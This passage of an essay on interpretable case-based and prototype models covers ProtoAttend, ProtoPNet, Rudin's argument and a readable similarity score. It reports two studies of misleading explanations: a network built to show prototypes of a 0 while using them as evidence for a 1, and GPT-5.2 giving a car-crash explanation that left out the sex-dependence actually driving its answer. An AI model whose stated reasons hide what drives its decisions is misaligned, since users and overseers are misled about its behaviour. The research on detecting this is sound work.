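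*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) describes a mismatch between how a prototype looks and what it does. Its networks learn prototypes of handwritten digits and turn them back into pictures for the user. In an experiment with two digits, the researchers tried to build a network that predicts accurately and displays pictures of a 0 while using the prototypes internally as evidence for a 1. Stored patients are real records rather than generated pictures, but they too can play a role that their appearance does not suggest, as the wrong-class prototypes in ProtoAttend did.

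The ratings in ProtoAttend's user study can't reveal such mismatches, because participants could rate a match highly even if it depended on a hidden marker. A more useful study would have people predict what the model will do when a particular feature changes.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides a design for testing whether the attended examples are the model's reasons. Five language models predicted how another model would answer a question similar to one it had already answered, with and without seeing its written explanation of the first answer. For the tables of patients, employees and customers, the similar question was about a real case that differed from the original in at most two features.

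For each of the ten models for which the paper gives separate figures, between 5.8 and 15.1 per cent of the explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve, so the answer depended on sex, which the explanation had not mentioned.

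The list of North scans would probably fail in the same way. A radiologist who saw two diseased lungs would expect the diagnosis to stay the same if the letter in the corner were removed. Researchers could show one group of radiologists only the list and another group the list with the features behind each match, then ask both to predict the model's output for altered scans. If the second group did better, the features would have provided information that the stored examples alone did not.

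### Models that reason from cases by design

Many people who build models around prototypes want to avoid explanations added afterwards. Rudin (2018) gives the best-known argument for this approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Rudin warns that trying to explain opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practice in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, and could cause serious harm. The alternative is to build models that are interpretable in the first place. Rudin also helped develop ProtoPNet, an image classifier meant to be interpretable in this way.

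The table of votes exactly describes the model's last step, whereas an explanation added afterwards is usually a second, simpler model whose predictions may differ from the original's. The table also lets a doctor dispute specific records. If patient A's diagnosis was wrong, the doctor can correct the record and run the model again.

These objections leave that advantage intact, but they show that it covers little of the model. In TabPFN-3 and ProtoPNet, the encoder that determines which cases count as similar is a deep network, the kind of opaque model that Rudin warns about. Using feature attribution to explain its similarity scores would still mean adding an explanation to a black box. Hoffmann and colleagues do not reject prototype models, but they urge caution where people can't easily spot a strange match, as in medical imaging.

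A stricter version of Rudin's proposal would make the similarity measure readable too. For a table of patients, the score could be a weighted distance between named features:

$$s_n = -\sum_j w_j\,(x_j - x_{n,j})^2.$$

Here $w_j$ is a fixed importance for feature $j$, such as age or glucose level. Each stored patient's score is then the sum of one part per feature. A doctor could see that patient A ranked above patient B because A was closer in glucose level, even though B was closer in age. If the hospital were one of the features, the doctor could also see its share of the score.

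Using raw features would probably reduce accuracy. KernelICL was about five points more accurate than nearest neighbours on raw features, although learning the importances $w_j$ might recover part of that gap. A hospital with a dozen well-chosen measurements per patient could reasonably accept the loss. The option is much less attractive for scans, whose raw features are pixels. In the Matching Network experiment, comparing pixels directly recognised fewer than half of the handwritten characters, while a learned encoder recognised nearly all of them.
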